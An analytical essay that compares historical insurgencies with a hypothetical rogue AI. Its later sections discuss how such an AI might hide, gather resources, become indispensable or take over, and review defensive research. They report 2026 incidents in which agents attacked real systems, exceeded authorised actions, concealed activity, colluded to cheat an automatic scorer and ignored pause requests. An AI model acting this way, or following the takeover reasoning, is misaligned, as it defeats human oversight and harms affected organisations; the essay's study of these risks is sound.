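Chiang took advice from German officers for his fifth attack, which began that autumn. His troops advanced a few kilometres, built blockhouses whose guns covered each other, connected them by road, and only then moved on. His columns stayed too close to reinforcements for the Red Army to destroy them. A blockade kept out salt and medicine. The party's leaders, who had sidelined Mao, tried to hold the edge of the base with their own fortifications, but they had little artillery and no air support. In April 1934 they lost the town of Guangchang and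 thousands of men.

About 86,000 people broke out in October 1934 and began the Long March. By December the column had lost more than half of them, many to desertion. A year after setting out, Mao's part of the column reached the north-west with fewer than 8,000. Other columns arrived in 1936, but the whole force was still small enough for Chiang to hope to destroy it. He was preparing to do so in December 1936 when one of his own generals, Zhang Xueliang, arrested him at Xi'an and held him for two weeks, until he agreed to stop fighting the communists and resist Japan.

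Japan launched a full invasion in July 1937, destroyed many of Chiang's best divisions around Shanghai, and drove his government far inland. Japanese troops held the cities and railways of northern China but were too few to hold the villages, and Nationalist officials had fled. The communists, now based at Yan'an, sent small units into these villages to set up local governments and recruit. By the party's own figures, its armies grew from roughly 50,000 men in 1937 to more than 900,000 in 1945.

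The Chinese communists suffered badly when they massed too early. In August 1940 they attacked railways across northern China with about 100 regiments. The Japanese responded by burning villages and killing their inhabitants, and the population of the northern bases fell from 44 million to 25 million by the communists' count. The communist armies went back to fighting in smaller units.

After Japan's surrender, Soviet troops occupying Manchuria let the communists move in and take Japanese weapons, though historians dispute how many. When full civil war resumed in 1946, Chiang had about three times as many soldiers as the communists. In March 1947 he captured Yan'an, which Mao chose to abandon. Chiang had scattered his best troops among Manchurian cities that he struggled to supply. At Changchun, communist besiegers turned back civilians who tried to leave, and perhaps 150,000 starved. The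 Nationalists lost about 470,000 men in Manchuria in autumn 1948 and more than 500,000 in central China that winter. Mao proclaimed the People's Republic in October 1949.

In 1964 Mao told Japanese visitors that his party could not have taken power without Japan's invasion of China. The invasion probably did give the communists time and space, but other armed groups behind Japanese lines had the same opportunity and did far less with it. Chiang's mistakes, including printing money until it was almost worthless, also helped the communists after 1945.

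### Cuba: a small force and a hollow army

Fidel Castro landed in eastern Cuba in December 1956 with 81 companions. The army scattered them within days, and about 20 regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains. An underground organisation in the cities sent them recruits, money and weapons.

In summer 1958 the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, sent about 10,000 troops against some 300 rebels. The rebels ambushed the columns in the narrow valleys and captured more than 400 soldiers. They handed the prisoners over to the Red Cross, showing the rest of the army that surrender was safe. Castro then sent Guevara and another commander, Camilo Cienfuegos, west with fewer than 250 men between them.

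The United States stopped selling Batista arms in March 1958, and in December its ambassador told him he no longer had American support. At the end of the month Guevara attacked the city of Santa Clara with a few hundred fighters and captured an armoured train full of troops and weapons. Batista fled early on 1 January 1959. Castro called a general strike to stop the generals from forming a government of their own, and garrisons across the island surrendered.

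Cuba's rebels won with at most a few thousand armed fighters against a government force of around 40,000. They had barely begun to build the regular army that Guevara later called essential, so Cuba is the best evidence against the claim that dispersed movements must first become armies. But Batista's government was an unusually weak opponent. He had taken power in a coup, and his officers had little reason to fight for him once Washington and much of the middle class had stopped supporting him. Later governments in Latin America, and the United States, were quicker to take small guerrilla bands seriously.

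### Afghanistan: from village presence to national rule

American and Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power in late 2001. Clark (2021) recounts in *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)* that many of its fighters went home and its leader, Mullah Omar, offered to surrender. The Americans refused and hunted the remnants, often on false tips from Afghans with scores to settle. Clark argues that the raids, detentions and torture started the rebellion they were supposed to prevent.

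The Taliban's leaders spent most of the next twenty years in Pakistan. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, Pakistan also gave them strategic advice and helped their fighters recruit, train and recover. From Pakistan, they rebuilt a presence in the Afghan countryside. By early 2021 they held the areas around 15 of the 34 provincial capitals and had cut many of the roads that supplied those cities.

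American aircraft had kept the Taliban from massing to take the cities. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw, and it and the Taliban promised not to attack each other, but the Taliban remained free to attack the Afghan army. American aircraft dropped 7,423 bombs and missiles in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020, almost half of those before the deal. The United States also made the Afghan government release 5,000 Taliban prisoners and keep its troops on the defensive.

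President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that the last American troops would leave Afghanistan without conditions. Control of the country's districts then changed as follows.

| 2021 | Taliban control | Contested | Government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 77 | 194 | 129 |
| Mid-June | 104 | 201 | 94 |
| Mid-July | 216 | 118 | 73 |

The Taliban's hold on towns was at first weaker than these figures suggest. By Clark's count, the government still held every provincial capital and all but 31 district centres on 1 May. But its officials were often isolated in the district centre while the Taliban ran the surrounding villages, so a single surrender could give the Taliban the district.

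Taliban committees specialised in arranging these surrenders. Once fighters had cut the road to a post, village elders told its commander that no reinforcements were coming and that his men could go home if they left their weapons and vehicles behind. Seven posts in Laghman province had accepted such terms by mid-May. A resident of one district in Paktika told Clark's colleagues that each soldier there got 5,000 afghanis for the journey and that nobody fired a shot. In *Collapse and Conquest* (2021), published by the British institute RUSI, the RUSI researcher Antonio Giustozzi said that the Taliban also offered officials jobs under the new government.

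The commanders had good reason to believe the elders. Aircraft supplied many of their posts, and most of the foreign contractors who maintained the aircraft left in the withdrawal. Between spring and June the share of the air force's Blackhawk helicopters fit to fly fell from 77 to 39 per cent. The Portland Press Herald reported that some police had gone unpaid for six months or more. President Ashraf Ghani replaced nearly all the army's corps commanders during the year, and until late July he refused to give up exposed posts and concentrate on defending the cities.

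Surrenders then spread from district to district. *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat*, by Ruttig and Sadat, found that 11 of Paktia's 14 districts fell within six days. Some units fought hard. Herat, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah held out for nearly a month, and an ambush in Faryab killed 24 of the army's best commandos. But the first provincial capital fell on 6 August and Ghani fled Kabul on the 15th, a faster collapse than even the Taliban had expected. An analyst quoted by Euronews (2021) said the Taliban had wanted to "induce a political collapse" instead of fighting battles.

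The Taliban massed fighters around the cities mostly after the aircraft that used to attack them for doing so had gone. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), an American government inquiry, attributes the collapse to the decision to withdraw, the loss of morale that followed, and the failure of the American and Afghan governments, over twenty years and at a cost of nearly $90 billion, to build an army that could supply itself. Najibullah's government, which the Soviet Union had prepared more carefully, lasted three years after the Soviet withdrawal.

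### Why surrenders spread so fast

A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps explain these sudden collapses. Suppose an army has 100 posts. The men in one are starving and will surrender whatever happens. The next post will surrender once one other has, the next once two have, and so on. After the starving post surrenders, all the others follow one by one. But suppose the second post's commander is slightly braver and waits until two others have surrendered. Then only the starving post surrenders, and the other 99 hold out.

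The two armies are so alike that an observer could hardly tell them apart before the first surrender. Insurgents can improve their chances by making surrender safe, as Castro and the Taliban did, or by spreading news of each surrender. They can't easily know how close the army is to collapse, which is one reason such victories surprise the winners. The model may also explain why Ghani's delay was harmful, because each post he left to run out of food was one more that might surrender first.

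### Algeria: a military defeat and a political victory

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war against French rule in November 1954 with about 70 small attacks. In 1957 French paratroopers broke up its bombing network in Algiers, using torture on a large scale. The civilian official responsible for the city's police later said that about 3,000 people had disappeared in custody.

That September the French completed the Morice Line, an electrified fence with minefields and patrols along the Tunisian border. It cut the guerrillas off from the FLN's camps in Tunisia, and units that tried to cross in early 1958 lost several thousand men. In 1959 General Maurice Challe began sweeping Algeria one region at a time with a large mobile reserve, leaving smaller units behind to track survivors. The army also moved about two million villagers into camps and guarded settlements. By 1960 the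 guerrillas had lost perhaps half their strength and could seldom operate in groups larger than a few dozen. That June, commanders from the region around Algiers secretly met President Charles de Gaulle in Paris to discuss a ceasefire, without the approval of the FLN's leaders abroad.

In September 1959, de Gaulle had already offered Algerians a vote on their future. Keeping Algeria required about 400,000 troops, many of them conscripts, and was damaging France's relations with its allies and with newly independent countries. When de Gaulle visited in December 1960, huge crowds of Muslims marched in Algiers under FLN flags. The army had beaten the guerrillas but had not persuaded the population to accept French rule. In January 1961, three-quarters of voters approved self-determination in a referendum. Challe and three other generals tried and failed to seize power in Algiers that April.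 France signed a ceasefire in March 1962, and Algeria became independent in July.

French law treated Algeria as part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there, so leaving was much harder than leaving Indochina. France could still leave because its government in Paris would survive the withdrawal, while Batista in Cuba and Ghani in Afghanistan had no other country to govern.

The FLN contributed more to this outcome than the fighting inside Algeria suggests. It had a government in exile, diplomats at the United Nations, and an army of about 30,000 in Tunisia and Morocco, where a French attack would do France serious diplomatic damage. That army did little to defeat the French, but it largely decided who would replace them. After keeping the war going inside Algeria for nearly eight years, the guerrillas there mostly lost the contest to govern. In summer 1962 the external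 army marched on Algiers, defeated some of them, and put its ally Ahmed Ben Bella in power.

### Syria: a stronghold with a protector

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) was an Islamist group whose leader, Abu Muhammad al-Jawlani, had broken with Islamic State in 2013 and al-Qaeda in 2016. It governed much of Idlib, in north-western Syria, and defended it openly against Bashar al-Assad's government, which had Russian air support. HTS was losing in the winter of 2019–20 when an air strike killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers stationed in Idlib. Turkey responded by hitting the Syrian army with drones and artillery, and in March 2020 Russia and Turkey agreed on a ceasefire. Turkish troops stayed in the enclave, so Assad's government could still bomb Idlib but could not retake it without fighting Turkey.

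*The Patient Efforts Behind Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Success in Aleppo* (Zelin, 2024) describes how HTS made good use of the pause. It opened a military college in 2021, brought rival factions under one command by persuasion or force, and developed attack drones. A civilian administration ran ministries, courts and road projects. In December 2023 HTS set up an office to encourage government soldiers to defect, and during the offensive its drones dropped leaflets with the office's phone numbers. Al Majalla's *From jihadists to Syria's new rulers, HTS's evolution explained* puts HTS's strength at 18,000 fighters, about 5,000 of them foreigners.

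The offensive began on 27 November 2024. HTS seems to have wanted more of the Aleppo countryside and some relief from bombing. New Lines Magazine's *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo* (2024) says Aleppo "was never meant to fall", but the city fell within four days. The administration sent 100,000 loaves of bread from Idlib and had its own men at checkpoints the day after the rebels arrived. Assad asked Russia for help, but Russian forces were tied down in Ukraine and could offer little beyond a few air strikes, according to the Stimson Center's *What Turkey Hopes to Gain from the HTS Offensive in Syria*. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad before. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, December 8, 2024* (2024) reports that eleven days into the offensive, the government was negotiating its surrender as Assad fled to Moscow.

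Long War Journal's *Who liberated Damascus?* (2024) reports that southern rebels, who had announced their coalition only on 6 December, reached the capital before HTS. They had no protected enclave or military college, so in the south the government's collapse was enough to let them advance. HTS's preparation mattered more for starting the collapse and for taking charge afterwards, when Jawlani became president under his real name, Ahmed al-Sharaa.

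Idlib shows that a movement can hold a stronghold and go on to take power. But Idlib survived because the Turkish army made attacking it too dangerous. Without that protection, it might have fallen in 2020, as Kilinochchi did in 2009.

### Colombia: massing against air power

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) decided in 1982 to turn its rural bands into an army that could take Bogotá. Taxes on the cocaine trade paid for rapid expansion. From 1996 the FARC massed hundreds of fighters at a time against isolated bases, and in March 1998 it destroyed much of an elite army battalion at El Billar. That November more than 1,000 guerrillas captured Mitú, a provincial capital in the Amazon. The government flew troops in through a Brazilian airstrip and retook the town within three days.

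President Andrés Pastrana also withdrew his forces from an area the size of Switzerland that month to allow peace talks. FARC now had an army and a safe haven, much like the Chinese communists in 1946. But Colombia was acquiring gunships that could find a column at night. It was also acquiring, with American money, dozens of helicopters that could land reinforcements before a base fell. Guerrillas who massed for an attack exposed themselves to air attack and no longer had time to defeat the garrison.

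Talks collapsed in February 2002, and the army re-entered the zone. FARC went back to small units, ambushes and landmines. From 2008, guided bombs killed several of its leaders. Its strength fell from perhaps 17,000 fighters in 2002 to about 8,000 a decade later. The 2016 peace agreement gave it guaranteed seats in Congress and promises of land reform, but not control of the government, which it had fought for.

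FARC massed just as the United States was increasing its support for Colombia. The Taliban waited until the Americans had promised to leave Afghanistan.

### How rebels approach a capital

*Capitals Under Siege* (Uzonyi 2025) compared how rebels fought for capitals between 1989 and 2019. In his terms, a group that formed elsewhere can lay siege to the capital by digging in nearby, or blitz it by rushing in from a distance. A group that formed in the capital can stay and fight there, or leave and raid it from outside.

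He counted each year of each group's war separately. Rebels won in 7 of the 44 years in which they besieged the capital (16 per cent), but in only 16 of the other 1,803 (0.9 per cent). The link between siege and victory remained when he adjusted for the rebels' strength, the country's wealth and size, and other differences. He found no reliable link between a blitz and victory.

An attack on Chad's capital in 2008 shows the danger of a blitz. Three rebel groups drove nearly 800 kilometres from Darfur in pick-ups and other vehicles, entered N'Djamena on 2 February and reached the presidential palace the next day. The army held the palace with tanks while helicopters attacked the rebels from behind. The rebels had committed most of their force and had no position nearby to fall back to, so they retreated that night. By contrast, the Taliban failed twice to take Kabul in 1995, each time withdrew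 to territory they controlled, and captured the city in September 1996.

A siege may still be more a sign of approaching victory than a cause of it. Only a group that has already beaten off counter-attacks and organised its supplies can stay dug in outside a capital. Uzonyi adjusts for strength on a five-point scale, which can miss a rapid change. The National Patriotic Front of Liberia, for example, grew from 168 fighters when it invaded in December 1989 to more than 10,000 about three months later.

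According to *Hit where it hurts* (Reeder and Uzonyi, 2025), Charles Taylor's rebel movement in Liberia changed its route as it grew stronger. While it was weak, it circled among the towns of Nimba County, where many people hated the government. Once reinforcements and recruits arrived, it marched almost 400 kilometres to the capital, Monrovia, in about five months. West African troops then kept it from taking the whole city, and Taylor became president only after an election in 1997.

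Reeder and Uzonyi studied 3,940 towns and cities in 29 countries between 2000 and 2020. Rebels were more likely to attack places with assets such as minerals or an airport, and less likely to attack places that were hard to reach or well defended. Strong groups seemed to head straight for the capital, moderately strong ones zigzagged between useful towns, and weak ones spiralled around their home area. Reeder and Uzonyi call this pattern preliminary, and only one group in their comparison was stronger than its government.

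The siege data leave out the Taliban's return and the fall of Assad. The Taliban's slow encirclement of Afghan cities fits Uzonyi's argument, while HTS's rapid advance south looks more like a successful blitz. The data also end before April 2026, when al-Qaeda's branch in Mali and its allies attacked almost simultaneously from Kidal in the north to the edge of the capital, Bamako, and took all or part of several cities, according to Long War Journal's *JNIM and allied rebels surge across Mali, take several cities, pressure capital* (2026).

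### What the winners had in common

| Movement | Where it was safest | What changed for its opponent | Its own army before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese communists | Yan'an and rural bases | Japan invaded, then surrendered | More than a million regular troops |
| Castro's rebels | Sierra Maestra | American support ended | A few thousand fighters at most |
| Taliban | Pakistan | American troops and aircraft left | Massed mainly in the last months |
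| FLN | Tunisia and Morocco | France decided to negotiate | About 30,000 abroad, who did not defeat France |
| HTS | Idlib, behind Turkish troops | Russia and Hezbollah could not help | About 18,000 fighters |

All five had somewhere to recover and leaders who could act for the whole movement when a chance to take power came. This fits Sinno's argument that a movement with a safe haven needs central command. Only the Chinese communists had to defeat most of a large regular army. The others needed enough organised force to exploit their opponent's weakness and keep rivals from taking over, which can be much less than victory in a conventional war requires.

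In every case the opponent also lost something it depended on. Some of these losses were luck for the insurgents. Mao did not cause Japan's invasion of China, nor did HTS cause Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The FLN and the Taliban did more to bring about their opponents' losses, because France and the United States left partly to escape wars that the insurgents had kept going. Even so, de Gaulle and Biden chose when and how to leave, and Ghani chose to keep his men in posts he couldn't supply.

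Movements that lost often had similar strengths to those that won. The PKK had mountain refuges and a single leader for forty years, and FARC had money, a haven and more fighters than Castro. Neither faced an opponent that was about to collapse or withdraw. At the average rate of about one rebel victory per 100 years of irregular war, a movement that kept fighting for twenty years would have about an 18 per cent chance of winning in that time. Survival allows more time for the opponent to weaken, but the movement may not last until that happens.

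## What the record suggests about a rogue AI's aims

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human wishes. Researchers who plan for one have begun to treat it somewhat like an insurgent, an opponent that is hard to find and may be in many places at once. Insurgents could hide, which helped them survive, or build the large forces they usually needed to govern. A rogue AI might face a similar choice, but its differences from a guerrilla army could make that choice easier or harder.

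### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players took the parts of the US president's senior national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

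The story began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learned a week later in the story that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by themselves. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their aims.

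At first, the players advised preparing for a confrontation around Taiwan if China had attacked, but seeking China's help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI had. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess might have set the two governments against each other while the agents kept spreading.

Many players thought the agents had spread so widely that an effective US response might be nearly impossible, and that the country had neither the plans nor the means for one. In all four runs, players wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and a way to shut down selected machines. Some players thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment that the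 response needed.

RAND's designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread, so the exercise can't show that a real AI could spread that far. It is better evidence of how prepared governments are, because people who had held senior posts knew of no plan for such a crisis. The imagined agents had also gone beyond hiding and taken over factories, which gave governments fixed places to attack.

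### Measures with worldwide reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

One option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, other nuclear powers might think they were under attack, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

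Another option was to shut down the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the largest exchanges would disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

The last was to release specialised AI programs, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are the most likely of the three to work, but nobody has built them, and people might lose control of them too. The programs would have a large advantage in computing power, because they could use whole data centres while a rogue AI would have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices".

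He concludes that none of the three is reliable and that governments should put prevention and advance planning first. But he leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His result is a little like finding that no single operation could have cleared all of Algeria in 1959, when General Challe did much better by clearing it one region at a time.

### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

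The framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) gives local measures a larger role. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Gruetzemacher argues that governments need response plans for the extremely costly cases. No plan would help in the impossible ones, so he wants governments to change infrastructure beforehand to move as many of them as they can into the extremely costly category.

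Gruetzemacher divides the serious cases into accidents and adversarial incidents. In an accident, automated systems might react to each other faster than people can intervene, and automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges could stop them. In an adversarial incident, an AI works against human control, so he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. These range from steps that affect at most one data centre to shutting down power and production over wide areas, which could harm billions of people.

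He sorts adversarial cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has established itself:

| | Barely established | Deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of simple agents, each weak but hard to remove completely |
| More capable | A newly independent system that still relies on machines defenders can identify | An entrenched AI that controls assets and plans against its opponents |

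The swarm is the closest to a dispersed guerrilla movement. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure an AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but it might survive in one region with only some of them. In much the same way, a guerrilla movement needs less to survive than to govern.

Gruetzemacher's work and Vermeer's are not independent evidence, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and relies on it for several points. Neither had a real case of a rogue AI to study.

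### What an AI might aim for

An AI's aim here means the result its behaviour works towards, whether or not it experiences wanting anything. The aim matters because the distinction between survival and power is important only if the AI aims for more than survival.

If an AI's only aim were to keep running, it would have power, by the definition used for insurgents, for as long as it lasted. Dispersal might be enough for it. It would need some machines and electricity, and it would have little reason to provoke anyone.

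An AI that aimed to direct industry, computing or territory would need much more, including facilities to make chips, generate electricity and repair robots. These facilities are large, fixed and easy to see. An AI that openly seized them would be in the position of a garrison like the one at Dien Bien Phu, which depended on its airstrip. Its enemies would know where it was and could cut its supplies, including the power lines to its data centres.

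Rebel-held Idlib survived because Turkish troops protected it, and a government or company might likewise protect a rogue AI that it found useful. An AI could also be safe without hiding if hospitals, banks and power grids depended on it to function. Governments would then hesitate to attack it because they would harm civilians, just as some armies hesitate to shell a populated town.

The two aims may merge. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an AI with a modest goal might still try to gather them. Even an AI whose only goal was to persist might come to seek machines of its own, because owners eventually replace the machines it borrows. But each attempt to get more would raise the risk of discovery, so a cautious AI might stop at very little.

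### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. In each, testers asked a model to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. They told the model it had no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

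Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal their actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the task. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on attacking.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then decided this was too generous to its models. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate with wide access to records and staff.

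A case outside Anthropic's assessment complicates the finding on concealment. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a security challenge with internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities to press a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code, which the programmer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

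This agent concealed what it was doing, but AISI judged that it did so to complete its assigned task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

The largest incident took place at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages during security tests. They then broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

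Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would judge them, so that they could cheat. The attack was also pointless, because most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it.

So far, AI agents that have slipped out of control have mostly been trying to finish their work. But at OpenAI some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group, a small example of an ordinary goal leading to a search for resources. In all three cases the testers had asked for hacking and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in normal use, and even weaker evidence about an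 AI that aimed to survive or to rule.

### Copies, discipline and speed

Sinno's trade-off between control and safety might not apply to copies of one AI. A guerrilla leader has to send orders because he can't be sure what a distant commander will do. Identical copies might reach the same decision without exchanging messages. They would not steal the payroll or need months of training, and an AI with enough computers could add copies much faster than a movement can recruit.

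The OpenAI agents partly support this. More than 50 found the shared messages within a few hours of the first one. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help others, a kind of sacrifice that guerrilla commanders seldom make.

But copies had problems of discipline too. Agents running a single experimental model carried out most of the attack, yet they duplicated each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong, and a few destroyed work to stop others from transferring private data. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but dropped them when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A group that accepts orders so easily could also accept false ones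 from its enemies. The agents had the same training, but their different tasks and information were enough to make them act differently.

The agents' messages eventually exposed them. Coordination gave the defenders evidence, as it does in a war against underground cells, but nobody put that evidence together for almost two months. An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May. On 4 July the agents caused so much traffic that a software service failed, and the staff who repaired it wiped the messages without realising their importance. The agents were in contact again by 8 July, and OpenAI understood what was happening only after a security alert on 19 July.

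A rogue AI may differ from an insurgency most in its speed. HTS spent more than four years building its army in Idlib. A very capable AI that gained a large data centre might have thousands of coordinated copies at work the same day, before its opponents had agreed that there was a problem. It could not build power stations or chip factories that quickly, so concentrating fast would help it most with work that needs only computers.

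### Hardware, time and opponents

In other respects a rogue AI would be worse off than guerrillas. A band in the hills can live on what one village gives it, and its members can walk away from a lost battle. An AI stops when its machines stop, and people own nearly all the machines, the power stations and the factories that make spare parts. The attack on Hugging Face by agents at OpenAI wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for another week. Both groups ran on computers that OpenAI controlled.

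Waiting is also less useful to an AI than to a guerrilla. A guerrilla who hides for ten years can return to face much the same army, perhaps with a weaker government behind it. A hidden AI would probably face much more capable systems within a year or two. By September 2026 Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models. In a simulated test, the newer models did serious harm in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

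Gruetzemacher thinks that a system that expects a newer one to replace it may take significant risks. Insurgents who massed their forces too early often met with disaster, as Giap did at Vinh Yen and FARC did in Colombia. A rogue AI might have to choose between acting too early and becoming obsolete. The pressure to act early would be weaker if it could improve itself as fast as its rivals, but nobody knows whether a system with little computing power could do that.

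Unlike the French in Algeria, a rogue AI's opponents would have no home to withdraw to, so they would have good reason to fight on even after heavy losses. They might still fail to act together, for example if a company kept a suspicious system running because it was profitable, or if one country left others to pay for the response.

The remaining routes by which insurgents took power are building a superior force and waiting for the opponent to collapse. A war between great powers could weaken the defenders as Japan's invasion weakened Chiang Kai-shek, which is why the disagreement in RAND's exercise over whom to blame is so worrying. It would be a mistake to give a rogue AI the one-in-ten chance that guerrillas had in irregular wars, because that figure comes from wars between people.

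### Whether one hidden AI is enough

A different exercise, held in Washington, was based on a published scenario called *AI 2027*. One participant recalled that the players faced an AI that had obviously gone rogue, and that they responded by unplugging servers in every country, which took several months. By then, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. When the game ended, most players agreed that they had lost because the AI would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps through persuasion, hacking or something they had not thought of.

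The game stopped before the AI did any of this, so the defeat was the players' prediction. They had a serious argument for it, because the defenders would have to block every route that a much cleverer system could take back to power. The defenders had also switched off the AI systems that might have helped them find it.

The opposing argument is that hiding would deprive the AI of the computing power it needed. A few computers can run only a limited number of copies and calculations, and any attempt to get more computing power gives defenders something to notice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that even an AI far beyond human ability would be subject to the limits of computation and physics. That is true, but it leaves open how much such a system could do within those limits, especially if it could persuade people to act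 for it.

An example with invented numbers helps to show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a hidden AI has one ten-thousandth of the defenders' computing power and doubles its own every month, while theirs stays the same. It will catch up in a little over 13 months. If the defenders have a 20 per cent chance of finding and stopping it each month, it has about a 5 per cent chance of catching up. That rises to about half if the defenders' monthly chance is only 5 per cent, or if it stays at 20 per cent but the AI doubles its computing power every week. The real odds would depend on how quickly a hidden AI can grow and how soon anyone notices, and there is little evidence on either.

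The history of insurgencies partly supports the second argument, since few movements took power while still hiding. The incidents of 2026 support both sides. Human caution, ordinary security alerts and control of the hardware stopped the agents, but the agents at OpenAI had weeks to work before they were stopped.

An AI might also do enormous harm without taking control or ever matching its opponents' resources, for example by helping to create a dangerous pathogen. Guerrillas never had a weapon that could destroy the society they were fighting, so their record offers little reassurance about this risk. A prudent AI that depended on human power grids might hold back until it had its own robots and power supply, because society's collapse would endanger it too. But the agents of 2026 were not prudent, and a system as reckless as Mythos 5 might cause a catastrophe in pursuit of some task without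 working out what would happen to it afterwards.

Hiding therefore seems to hinder an AI that wants to rule much more than one that could do great harm by accident or on purpose. The first argument is strongest if a small system can become powerful through intelligence alone. Nobody has tested whether it can, and data on civil wars can't settle the question.

### What defenders can do

Defenders who can't find every copy of a rogue AI can still guard what it would need to become powerful. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power plants keep physical shut-off controls that no software can override, and that robots stop working unless people regularly reauthorize them. Supervising equipment for engineering pathogens more closely would help against an AI that stayed small. These measures don't require outthinking the AI, but they would be expensive and would work poorly if only a few countries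 adopted them.

Defenders also have the best chance early, when a capable system still relies on machines they can identify. The delay at OpenAI was mostly a failure to pass on warnings. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The equivalent for governments would be an agreed way to share evidence about who or what is behind an attack. RAND's players had to improvise one.

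Leaders would be more likely to order a shutdown in time if stocks of food, medicine and backup power made it less deadly. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown could deter an AI that was weighing its chances. The threat would do less to deter an AI that expected to be replaced soon or ignored the risks. The Washington players' experience is a reason to keep some AI systems running during a shutdown, if people can tell which ones are trustworthy.

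Gruetzemacher warns that if governments contained a rogue AI but restored networks and data centres while copies survived, they would face the same problem again. India's Maoists were nearly destroyed in the 1970s but recovered because the state left the forests alone afterwards. After an AI incident, people would be under far more pressure to return to normal, because they would need the computers and power lines the AI had been using.
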